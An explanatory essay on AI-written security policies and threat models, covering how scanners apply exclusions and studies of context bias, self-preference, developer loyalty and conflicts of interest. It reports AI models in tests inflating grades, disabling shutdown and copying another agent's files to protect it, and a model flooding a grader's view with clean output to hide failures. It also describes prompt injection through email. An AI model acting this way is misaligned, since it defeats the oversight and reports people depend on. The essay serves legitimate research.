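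A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its rules. Whether it crosses a trust boundary depends on who the user is. The email agent runs on the user's own computer and files, so a user who gets it to delete a folder has mostly done something they could have done anyway. The kernel's maintainers exclude actions by an administrator for the same reason. But if a shop runs a chatbot that can issue refunds, the customer is an outsider, and a jailbreak that produces a refund is theft. The exclusion "We do not accept reports of jailbreaks" might be reasonable in the email agent's policy and a serious mistake in the shop's. An assistant that has seen it in many policies could copy it into either.

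Two organisations can also each consider the other responsible for a problem. Magpie's maintainers exclude the model provider's infrastructure and the sandbox of the program that runs the model, because other people maintain them. This is probably right, but such an exclusion works only if the other organisation accepts the report. If the provider considers the reported behaviour a limitation that application developers must handle, and the developers consider it the provider's problem, neither will warn the user.

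### What the code can settle

Most of these exclusions combine a fact that an assistant can look up with a decision that somebody has to make.

| Question | What an assistant can find | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is Hive without a login requirement a vulnerability? | The setting that Hive ships with | Whether they support running it that way |
| May a direct caller of Hive's Metastore exceed its permissions? | The permission checks and how to turn them on | Whether they trust callers inside the network |
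| Is a malicious disk image the kernel's problem? | Connecting a disk's file system requires privileges | Whether the administrator is responsible for what is on the disk |
| Can Magpie's agent trust a project's settings file? | The agent reads the file | Whether reviewing changes to it is enough protection |
| Is prompt injection in the email agent a vulnerability? | The commands the model can request, and test results | How much risk users should bear |

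The first row shows an avoidable failure. In the Hive draft, Claude called a server with no login requirement a "non-default" configuration, ruled out reports about it, and then asked the maintainers to confirm what the default was. The assistant could have looked up the default in the repository, as it could have with the version number in the Unomi draft.

The maintainers will still need to make the decisions in the last column as models improve. The Metastore advisories would have improved Claude's guess, but the maintainers are free to depart from their past decisions. They may want to promise more than they used to or admit that they can't keep an old promise.

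The wording of an exclusion can limit the damage if the decision is wrong. *Security Decisions* lists the settled positions of the maintainers of Traefik, a program that routes web traffic. Each entry explains what the maintainers don't accept and describes the closest variant they do treat as a vulnerability, with published advisories as proof. According to the page, almost every area it covers has produced both closed reports and real vulnerabilities. Claude's new Hive entry about built-in functions does this in a simple form, excluding the functions themselves but not bypasses of the block.

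An assistant could draft entries in this form, and reviewers could test the second half. For the email agent, it might write: "We do not accept reports that the model followed an instruction in an email. We do accept reports that this caused a command to run without the user's approval." The maintainers would then have to consider whether they are willing to fix the second kind of problem.

Sometimes the maintainers won't yet know which reports count as vulnerabilities. For example, okumin was still considering whether Hive should support only one authorization system, Apache Ranger. If the maintainers choose Ranger alone, reports about the other systems might no longer count, and companies that rely on those systems would need to know. Until the maintainers decide, the draft should record this as an open question.

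## Does the written policy sway the AI tools that read it?

Like a coding assistant, an AI scanner reads files in a repository as it works, often including the security policy. If the policy excludes a kind of problem, the scanner may downgrade every matching finding before a person sees it. A human triager applies an exclusion to one report at a time, but anyone can scan a public repository, and each scan may apply the exclusion to everything it finds. The maintainers may never hear about most of those scans.

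### What AI scanners did with curl's policy

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. In May 2026, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos found a real vulnerability in it, a software developer ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on its code. The scanners found more real bugs. They also read the project's vulnerability policy, which then had 16 named exclusions, and used it to label a whole group of findings as bugs worth fixing but not security issues. The group included crashes that a malicious server could trigger, small memory leaks, and flaws that only someone who already controlled the curl command could exploit.

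One of the downgraded findings involved the way curl handles web forms. A user can list the parts of a form on the command line, and the function that goes through the list calls itself again for each part, with no limit. A long enough list uses up the memory available for such calls. The scanner wrote a configuration file of about 150,000 lines and crashed curl with it. It then noted that an attacker would have to get the user to run curl with the attacker's own arguments or configuration file, cited the policy, and filed the crash as an ordinary bug.

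The current text of curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* mostly supports that decision. It excludes attacks that trick a user into running a crafted curl command, because the attacker could have tricked the user into running something far more destructive. The scanner extended this exclusion to configuration files, which the entry doesn't mention. That is sensible because they hold the same options, but the reason for the exclusion is weaker there, since someone who can only supply a configuration file for curl can't use it to make the user run a different program. The maintainers might well have agreed with the scanner, but it was interpreting the policy rather than applying a stated rule.

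Wrongly downgrading a report usually does little harm at curl, because the maintainers aim to fix all known bugs, whether or not they count as vulnerabilities. Mistakes matter more with some exclusions. For example, the maintainers close a report without action if it is of low or medium severity and affects only releases more than three years old.

The developer found the results less noisy than those of similar scans on projects with no written policy. This is one person's impression, not a count, and the developer didn't report running the same scanners on curl without the policy. The results still included mismatches between the documentation and the code, which no exclusion covered, so the exclusion list probably filtered out some of the noise. Nobody has reported checking whether any of the downgraded findings deserved a higher rating.

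### Exclusions that give reasons

curl's list had grown to 19 entries by late November 2026. Most of them give a reason, and several also describe an exception.

| What curl excludes | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Small memory leaks | Long-running programs already have to cope with growing memory use | The leak is large, or the leaked memory holds sensitive data |
| Transfers that never end | Transfers also stall for harmless reasons, so applications need a way to stop them | The flaw gets past the usual countermeasures |
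| Crashes caused by a malicious server | Such a server can already do similar harm by stalling or sending huge amounts of data | Special circumstances make the crash more serious |
| URLs that curl and browsers read differently | They follow standards that don't fully agree | curl's parser has an obvious bug |

A bare line such as "Denial of service is out of scope" would cover the first three rows, but it would also cover the exceptions. If the policy gives a reason, the scanner can check whether that reason applies to the finding. For example, if a stalled transfer keeps going after the application has tried to stop it, the reason no longer applies, and the scanner has grounds to report the flaw. A reason also helps with cases the maintainers didn't foresee, although the configuration file shows that a scanner may apply it too broadly.

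The email agent's team could write, "We do not accept reports that the model followed an instruction in an email, because no command runs without the user's approval." A scanner that found a way around the approval step would then have a reason to report it. But the reason given in the policy has to be true. If an assistant wrongly assumed that the team had built an approval step, the exclusion would depend on a false assurance.

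No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of exclusions with and without reasons. The argument for giving reasons also depends on the scanner checking them against the code. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how often models do that.

### How context changes a verdict

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested whether a model's verdict on code depends on the words around it. They kept the code the same and changed one of three things: who supposedly wrote it, how the prompt described the task, or what an earlier automated check supposedly found. Each cue had a reassuring version and an alarming one, with two wordings of each.

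The eight models were GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models. They judged 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and their fixed versions, as well as 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Python and Java. Reassuring or alarming wording affected every model to some extent. The average gap between the reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author. These percentages are relative to what each model found with a neutral prompt, so a 33% gap would be about 20 flaws for a model that normally found 60.

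The table shows the gaps for four of the models on the C and C++ code, using one wording of each cue. A positive number means the model caught more vulnerable functions with the alarming version.

| Model | Author | Task description | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −4 points | +21 points | −9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | +14 points | +28 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 points | +20 points | +4 points |
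| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 points | +35 points | +41 points |

The negative numbers for GPT 5.2 mean it caught more flaws when the cue was reassuring. Reputation seems to have made it more careful, while an explicit "vulnerable" label made it less likely to flag the code.

The wording also affected the size of the gap. When Claude read that an earlier analysis had marked the code "SAFE", its detection rate was 12 points lower than with a neutral prompt. The rate was only about two points lower when it read just that the code had passed pre-merge checks. Detection generally fell more for flaws that a model can find only by reasoning about the program's state than for those with a recognisable pattern.

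### Better judgement or just more warnings?

The cues in this study mostly changed how readily a model flagged code, not how well it told vulnerable code from safe code. When the earlier result changed from "safe" to "vulnerable", Claude's detection rate for vulnerable functions rose by 28 percentage points, but its false alarm rate on fixed functions rose by 32. Shahriar and colleagues found the same pattern across all the models and cues, with the false alarm rate rising by an average of 0.994 points for each point gained in detection.

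A model could also change its verdict without finding the flaw. GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from "safe" to "vulnerable" when the prompt named a security expert as the author, but it identified the real problem in only two of them.

About half of the C and C++ functions the models flagged were vulnerable, which is roughly what guessing would achieve because half of the functions in the test were vulnerable. A model that can't tell the vulnerable version of a function from the safe one has little to rely on except the context. The models also saw one function at a time and couldn't run it, whereas the scanner that examined curl tested a suspected flaw by causing a crash. Current scanners use stronger models too, so the context could affect them much less.

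### False assurances and false alarms

A threat model contains more specific claims than "an earlier check found this code safe". It may state that a particular component checks its input, a claim that a scanner can verify. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested claims of this kind in October. They wrote a program that produces notes on which safety checks a C or C++ function contains and which may be missing. The researchers deliberately made some of the notes false, then had language models judge the function using them.

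The study collected 16,572 judgements from 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies, using 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, though not every model judged every pair. In the main comparison, a model was given either true or false notes about the same operations in the same function.

DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they falsely claimed that the missing check was there. When the notes falsely claimed that a fixed function lacked its check, the model's accuracy instead rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

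Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven other models, having fixed their hypothesis in advance. On average, false assurances moved the verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them six points away from "vulnerable". The difference between the two effects, calculated before rounding, was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). Four of the seven models caught significantly fewer real flaws when they read false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 points. Kimi K3, a recent model, had one of the two largest drops, so the problem isn't limited to old models.

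This qualifies the June result. The models tended to check claims that something was wrong and accept claims that everything was fine. If the notes had changed only how readily the models flagged code, false alarms and false assurances should have moved the verdicts by similar amounts, but they didn't. deepseek-chat disputed the false alarms in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise a false assurance, but it often didn't check for one unless asked.

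The size of the loss may not carry over to security policies. Some of the loss may have come from removing correct warnings, since the true notes on a vulnerable function could include a warning about the flaw, which the false notes replaced with an assurance. The functions were also short, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Two models didn't fit the pattern in the main tests, although one of them, qwen-plus, lost 11 points to false assurances on a later set of functions.

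Liu and Gao also cite a contrary finding from Thornton's *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (2026). Thornton tested eight frontier models in 9,366 trials and found that misleading code comments had no statistically significant effect on detection. Together, the studies suggest that the effect depends on the model, the claims in the text and where the text appears.

None of these experiments used a real SECURITY.md or threat model. The October study is closest to the case where a policy makes a factual claim about the code, such as "The command runner asks for approval." An exclusion is different because it may record a decision. If curl's maintainers have decided that small memory leaks aren't vulnerabilities, a scanner that follows that decision is working correctly. Following an exclusion is a mistake when nobody made the decision or when it was based on false information,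 but the exclusion's wording may not reveal either problem.

### When one model writes the policy and another reads it

One AI can write an exclusion and another can apply it to a scan the same day. Apache's programme uses these two steps, but the maintainers and the security team review the document between them. Some commercial tools include both steps.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the guide to its scanning service for businesses, Claude reads a project's code, writes a threat model, and uses it to decide what to flag and how severe each finding is. Users can edit the threat model and add documents about how they deploy the software. Anthropic says a threat model written from code can miss how a company deploys the software and which risks it has accepted. If a finding describes an attack that isn't possible in practice, the user can explain why and ask Claude to update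 the threat model.

That correction requires a finding someone can see, so it can't help when a mistake in the threat model keeps a flaw off the list. Dismissed findings also stay out of future scans, so a hurried dismissal can have a lasting effect. If a user instead marks a finding as fixed and Claude later finds the problem again, the service automatically reopens the finding.

OpenAI's Codex Security can take its scope from files already in the repository. The tool's instructions for writing a SECURITY.md, which appear in skills.sh's *Define a Security Policy* (2026), say that the file should describe what counts as a finding and what is out of scope. They describe the file as "policy context, not executable instructions". This distinction should help stop a file from taking control of the scanner, but an exclusion can still hide a flaw by leading the scanner to treat it as out of scope.

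OpenAI adds that AGENTS.md can mark areas as out of scope. The tool checks each possible flaw before reporting it, which can remove false alarms but can't recover flaws the scanner never looked for.

The evidence covers only parts of this chain. In the Hive draft, Claude wrote an unconfirmed guess about the network into AGENTS.md as a fact, so an AI author can make the initial mistake, though nobody knows how often. The curl scan shows that AI tools apply a project's written exclusions. The October study shows that some models accept false assurances that they could have refuted. But no published experiment seems to trace a single mistake from an exclusion that an AI wrote for a real repository to a scan that missed a flaw because of it.

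Running a second scanner may help less than maintainers expect. Two tools from different companies can make different mistakes about the code, but if both read the same policy, it can lead them to miss the same flaw. Maintainers could then mistake the tools' agreement for independent confirmation.

### Scanning without the policy

A project can test its policy by running some scans without it. The email agent's maintainers could copy the repository, remove SECURITY.md, AGENTS.md and the threat model from the copy, scan both versions with the same tool, and review the findings that appear only in the copy. Many will be false alarms that the policy rightly filters out, but a real flaw among them would point to the exclusion that hid it.

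One pair of scans isn't enough, because the results vary even when nothing has changed. Anthropic describes its scans as "stochastic by design", meaning that each run is partly random. The maintainers should repeat both versions a few times before attributing a difference to the policy. The extra scans cost money and their results take time to read. By Apache's figures, a scan with a reviewed threat model is about a fifth cheaper than one without. A project could run the test only for major releases and for changes to its exclusions.

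Everyday scans would be safer if the scanner searched first and applied the policy afterwards, as the tools did with the crash in curl. The scanner should keep downgraded findings in a separate list and name the exclusion it used for each. A maintainer can then read a sample and spot any exclusion that keeps removing serious-looking bugs. Liu and Gao tested a related idea by having deepseek-chat judge the code before it received the notes. This made true notes more useful, but improved results by only five points when the notes contained false assurances.

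Checking the assurances separately worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, the model first compared every claim with the code in a separate request, and the final prompt listed the claims that had failed. deepseek-chat then caught 66% of the vulnerable functions despite the false assurances, up from 54%, and did no worse when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was six points and could have been due to chance.

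Telling the model to be sceptical was less reliable. The most promising version relabelled every assurance as something to verify, and it raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, the gain shrank to eight points and was no longer statistically significant. Removing the assurances didn't help when they were false, and it lost useful information when they were true.

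A project can apply the separate check to the factual parts of its policy. For the email agent, it might ask the scanner to find the code that asks for the user's approval before a command runs. If the scanner can't find that code, the maintainers should correct the policy before the next scan uses it. The code can't show whether users run the agent in an isolated environment, so a person still has to take responsibility for that claim.

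## Do models judge their own work, and other models, too kindly?

A maintainer may ask "Is anything missing?" in the same conversation where the assistant drafted the threat model, so the assistant has to judge its own work. If the maintainer is using Claude Code and the email agent runs on Claude, the assistant is also judging its own developer's product.

Researchers have measured several biases that could matter here. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output when comparing several outputs. It might lead an assistant to choose its own threat model over a better one by a security engineer. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. An assistant might therefore approve a draft because it had just written it. A model may also favour other AI systems, especially its developer's,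 and play down the risks of the model that reads the user's mail.

### Choosing between its own work and someone else's

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a security engineer's threat model may still be better than an assistant's. If the assistant compares the two and chooses its own, it may be because it can't see what makes the human version better, not because it favours its own work.

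Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this problem. They took questions that a model had answered badly and measured how often it voted for its own answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. A small Qwen model voted for its own wrong answers 30% of the time, and for other models' wrong answers even more often.

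The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The paper's introduction attributes about 90% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same figure differently, so the exact share is unclear. Some bias remained. On a test of general helpfulness, it was about zero or slightly negative for Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but 12 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. One family of old models can't establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that larger models are fairer.

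Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove any recognisable writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten models scored the choices without being told who had made them. Seven gave their own choices a higher average score, but some of those choices also scored well with the other judges. Models showed no overall preference for their own choices once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

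*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also found no self-preference when GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries, although it tested only one model this way and could have missed a small effect. So self-preference seems weaker than the early studies suggested, at least when the model has no indication of which work is its own. An assistant that has just written a threat model does have that indication, because the draft is still in the conversation.

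### Asking for a rating in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and actions, and varied where the work appeared in the conversation. The main tests used four datasets.

| Dataset | What the models rated | Where the work came from |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real bugs in open-source projects | The model itself, or another model for comparison |
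| Code risk | Insecure patches written after a planted comment asked for them | The model itself, or another model for comparison |
| Computer use | Actions in 200 situations, such as opening a scam email | A fixed set that the models had not produced |
| Office email | Actions such as sending confidential documents to an outsider | The model itself |

In the fresh-context version, the user showed the model a piece of work in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the follow-up version, the work appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user asked the model to rate it. The researchers also had models produce and rate work in a single reply.

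For the bug fixes, they could check the ratings by running each project's tests. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random guesses score 0.5.

In a fresh context, the score was 0.99, so the model would order about one pair in 100 wrongly. The score fell to 0.92 with a follow-up question, or about eight wrong pairs in 100, and to 0.89 in a single reply, or about 11. It fell mainly because the model rated the bad patches more generously. These figures are for one model, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.

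In one of the code risk tests, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. That ratio doesn't show how many unsafe patches the model approved. Some individual risk ratings also dropped sharply. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after it had sent the document itself. Large increases also occurred, but they were five to ten times rarer.

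The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. When the researchers replaced the model's own reply with another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A team could therefore test an assistant on old threat models, find that it reviews them well, and still get poor reviews of the drafts it writes itself.

The researchers varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the code risk task and found that a larger budget didn't consistently reduce the bias.

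Not every model showed the bias in every setting. In a side test, seven of the ten models judged essays they had not written more harshly, on average, when the essays were presented as their own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests were much shorter than a session in which an assistant reads a whole repository. Nobody knows whether a long session makes the bias stronger or weaker.

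Even so, a maintainer can easily avoid the most doubtful arrangement by opening a new conversation and giving the assistant the draft and the repository. The assistant has to read the code again, which takes a little more computation. Khullar and colleagues say the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid this way. Whether the reviewer should also be a different model is a separate question.

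### Telling the model who wrote it

The researchers also asked models to rate an insecure patch in a fresh context, telling them that they had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings across these conditions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Just telling a model that it was the author did not produce the large effect that appeared when the patch was part of the conversation.

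Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. In another part of their experiment, they labelled the sets of story elements "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and it made no difference who had really made the selection. Compared with their scores without a label, six judges scored sets higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

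The two results are closer than they look, because half a point is 5% of the range on the March study's scale and 0.43 points is about 7% of the range on the other. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, about 2% of the range, and slightly lowered the feasibility score. Telling a model who wrote something may have a small effect that the March study treated as negligible. The effect can be much larger when the model's own work is in the conversation.

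The tasks also differ. A patch either passes its tests or fails them, but there is no correct choice of story elements. In a threat model, the assistant can check whether the email agent asks for approval before it runs a command, but it has to judge how severe a successful prompt injection would be, and a label may have more influence on that judgement. Labels can also reach a reviewer by accident. The commit that added JMeter's threat model credits Claude Opus 4.8 as co-author, so another Claude model that reads the project's history would see that name. No one seems to have tested whether such a credit changes a review.

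### Favouring its own developer

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants on a task that resembles a repository review. They gave Claude Code and Codex a file of written answers to grade. One model had produced all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Claude Code scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 higher than answers labelled GPT-4o. Codex did the reverse on one of the two sets of answers.

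The assistants also gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models, so they used the labels as a general guide to quality. That alone can't explain why the two assistants were biased in opposite directions. Their reports to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced the grades. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

The same researchers asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. But the researchers developed most of their tests by trying them on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than the other models. They also describe many of the biases as small.

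In a larger study, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, using 25 kinds of question. Other models scored each response from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was. The analysis adjusted for some stories being worse than others and some models being more favourable to every company.

Models from four companies showed a bias towards their own developer. The bias was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, on a scale where 1 means entirely favourable to the developer and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. This is a shift of about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.2 for Anthropic on the original five-point scale. The researchers found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

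The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the bias. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or do so accidentally, for example by training them on its employees' writing. The bias might also emerge without the developer doing anything to cause it. At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model showed the least. That may be real progress, or the newer models may behave better because they recognise a test. At least 23 responses from two Claude models included suspicions of this kind, such as that the user was checking whether the model would believe fabricated documents about Anthropic.

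Coding models also tend to choose their developer's services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming tasks that several companies' services could handle equally well. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to those services, and three had no such ties. Six of the ten chose the affiliated services significantly more often than the three did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The largest gap rose to 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and wrote several files.

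This could affect a threat model even if the drafter describes every threat fairly. An assistant that has connected the email agent to its own developer's storage service may later have to state whether the maintainers trust that service. It may also recommend its developer's content filter as the protection against hostile mail. The study didn't test either situation, and it included no Anthropic models.

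### Protecting other models

In *Value Leakage*, the name on the work influenced the grade. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gave models a stronger reason to be lenient. It tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a model had to grade another AI agent's answers, and a low grade meant that the agent would be shut down. Nobody asked the models to protect the other agent, but all eight did so in some of the tests. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown, or copied the agent's files to another server. They did this more often when their records showed that the other agent had cooperated well, and in some cases up to 99% of the time.

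The researchers were cautious about attributing this behavior to loyalty among AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), they suggested that the cause could be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or perhaps something like solidarity. A later replication confirmed the direction of the main results in most of the scenarios it repeated, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also supports the explanation based on a general aversion to harm. When the replicators replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade, they found no significant difference across four models between the protection given to the person and to the AI.

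Threat models rarely create such a situation. An assistant drafting the email agent's threat model is describing a product, and a harsh description would probably lead the team to add an approval step rather than shut down another model. The experiments may be more relevant if the maintainers ask an assistant whether to replace the agent's current model, particularly if the assistant and that model have worked together in the repository.

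### What this means for a threat model

Most of these studies measured a score or a choice between options. A threat model could be biased in other ways, such as a missing threat, a mild adjective or a slightly too broad exclusion. A bias that shifts a score by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale could still matter here, because an exclusion either closes a vulnerability report or leaves it open. If an assistant is undecided about whether successful prompt injection is a vulnerability or a known limitation, a slight bias could determine which it chooses.

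The biases also don't all make models more lenient. Gemini leaned against Google on one question. A model may know more about the published failures of its developer's products than about a rival's, which could make its threat models for its developer's products harsher and more accurate.

The maintainers could remove the model's name from a copy of the repository before they ask for a draft. But the assistant would then lose useful information, since some models resist prompt injection much better than others. The maintainers could give it the relevant test results instead, and add the name to the finished document themselves. This is a sensible precaution, though nobody has tested it on threat models.

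### An experiment that would measure the bias

No published study seems to have asked models to document the risks of both systems built on their own developer's models and systems built on rival models. The grading test with Claude Code and Codex is close, but it concerned the quality of written answers.

An experiment could start with 20 small applications like the email agent, each with ten known threats. Each application would have three versions, identical except that one would name a Claude model, one a GPT model and one an invented model. The name would appear in the configuration file, where an assistant would normally find it, because putting it in the request might reveal the purpose of the test. All versions would include the same invented results for resistance to prompt injection, so that the assistants had less reason to rely on what they knew about the real models.

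Claude Code, Codex and an assistant from an unrelated company would then write threat models for every version. Graders who couldn't see the names would count the known threats in each draft. The figures in this table are made up to show the calculation.

| Drafter | Agent runs on Claude | Agent runs on GPT | Agent runs on an invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Codex | 75% | 72% | 77% |
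| Unrelated assistant | 74% | 76% | 76% |

Here Claude Code finds nine points fewer threats when the agent runs on Claude than when it runs on GPT. The unrelated assistant also finds two points fewer, perhaps because of Claude's general reputation, so Claude Code's estimated bias towards its own developer is seven points. Codex finds three points fewer threats when the agent runs on GPT, while the unrelated assistant finds two points more, so Codex's estimated bias is five points. Without the unrelated assistant, the researchers could measure how much Claude Code and Codex disagree, but not how much each one's bias contributes.

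The exclusions could be biased even if the lists of threats were equally good, so besides counting threats, the researchers should write a set of bug reports, some valid and some not, and have people triage them using each draft. If valid reports about the Claude version get closed more often under Claude Code's drafts than under the others, the bias affects the exclusions, which are the most important part of the document.

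Researchers could use the same drafts to test self-attribution bias. They would ask each assistant to look for missing threats in its own draft and in another assistant's, asking about each draft once as a follow-up question and once in a new conversation. Since the researchers would know which threats were missing, they could count how many each review found.

AI drafts vary from run to run, so each assistant should write at least five for every version, which makes 900 drafts. A single request cost $1.33 in Amazon's ThreatForest study, and at that price the drafts would cost about $1,200. Most of the study's expense would be the graders' time. The researchers should choose their measures in advance and run a small trial first, because a bias as small as the one in Anthropic's or OpenAI's models on news stories could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between drafts.

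## Who has an interest in what the document says?

The studies of self-preference and company loyalty measured how AI models behave. A reader who relies on a threat model may also want to know who would gain if it understated or overstated the risks.

A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgement and they stand to gain from a particular conclusion. A judge who owns shares in a company whose lawsuit they are hearing has one, even if the ruling would have been the same without the shares. The term describes a position, so it isn't an accusation of dishonesty.

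### Who gains from which sentence

Suppose the email agent runs on Claude and its maintainers ask Claude Code to draft the threat model. Anthropic then sells both the drafter and the riskiest component in the document. It might gain if the draft plays down prompt injection. It might also gain if the draft attributes all the risk to users, because people would be less likely to blame the model when someone's tax returns leak. But Anthropic also sells security scans, and a long, alarming list of threats helps sell them.

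The maintainers are volunteers, and every exclusion saves them some free time. They also have a reason to be accurate, since their names are on the project and they probably use the agent themselves. Researchers who collect bounties want the list of exclusions to be short.

The email agent's maintainers are also its developers. If a company sold the agent, more people would have a stake in the wording. The sales staff would want the document to disclaim few properties, because disclaimers deter buyers, while the lawyers would probably want it to disclaim as many as possible.

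Whether the model has interests of its own is disputed, but training can give it tendencies that work much like interests, such as a habit of writing whatever a grader will approve. Reviewers can test for these tendencies and judge a draft without settling that dispute.

### A motive doesn't prove a bias

A draft can be biased without anyone intending it. Claude's guess that Hive's Metastore sits behind a network perimeter could have led to valid reports being closed, but Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from it. An assistant may copy a line that appears in many policies, or assume that everyone deploys a program the way most companies do.

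A company can also have a motive for bias without its models showing any measurable bias. Finke and Casper found favouritism in models from four companies but none in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba, which have as much to gain from it.

Actual documents are harder to judge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company estimated how dangerous its models were and explained why. In this part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how staff used the model. When summarizing the survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake presumably helped the company's case, but it is also easy to make in a hurry, and METR didn't call it deliberate.

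METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The company was therefore probably right, even though it had a motive to reach that conclusion and made an error.

Wording can be just as ambiguous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

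The public sentence is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate, so it is hard to call false. It is also unclear which wording would have served the company better, since a lower number might reassure regulators and a higher one might impress investors. METR could point out the difference only because it had read both versions, since looking at the company's motives would not have revealed it.

### Should a model describe systems like itself?

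One argument against having a model draft these documents is that it may share the blind spots of the system it describes. Suppose a malicious instruction fools the email agent because it looks like an ordinary calendar note. A model with similar training may also consider such notes harmless and omit them from the threat model. A model from another company would help somewhat, though companies train their models on much of the same public text.

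The company that trained the coding assistant also has an interest in what the document says. It chose the training examples and rewards, and could have unintentionally made the model less critical of the company's products. The measured effect was small for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could still change a close decision.

There is also some evidence of behaviour that could be called self-serving. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a session in which an AI grader checked whether the model had finished its work. The grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the session's record. Opus 4.8 decided the grader was wrong to reject its solution, so it stopped writing "failed" and produced a large amount of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

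Anthropic calls such cases very rare. It found that the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the task, in roughly 0.1% of training episodes. The model in that session seems to have been trying to get its work accepted, with no sign that it was protecting Anthropic or itself. But a drafter with the same habit might leave a doubtful point out of a threat model because a reviewer would probably question it.

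The same system card contains evidence on the other side. The model gave dishonest reports about its own coding work about five times less often than Mythos Preview did, and nearly 17 times less often than the older Sonnet 4.6.

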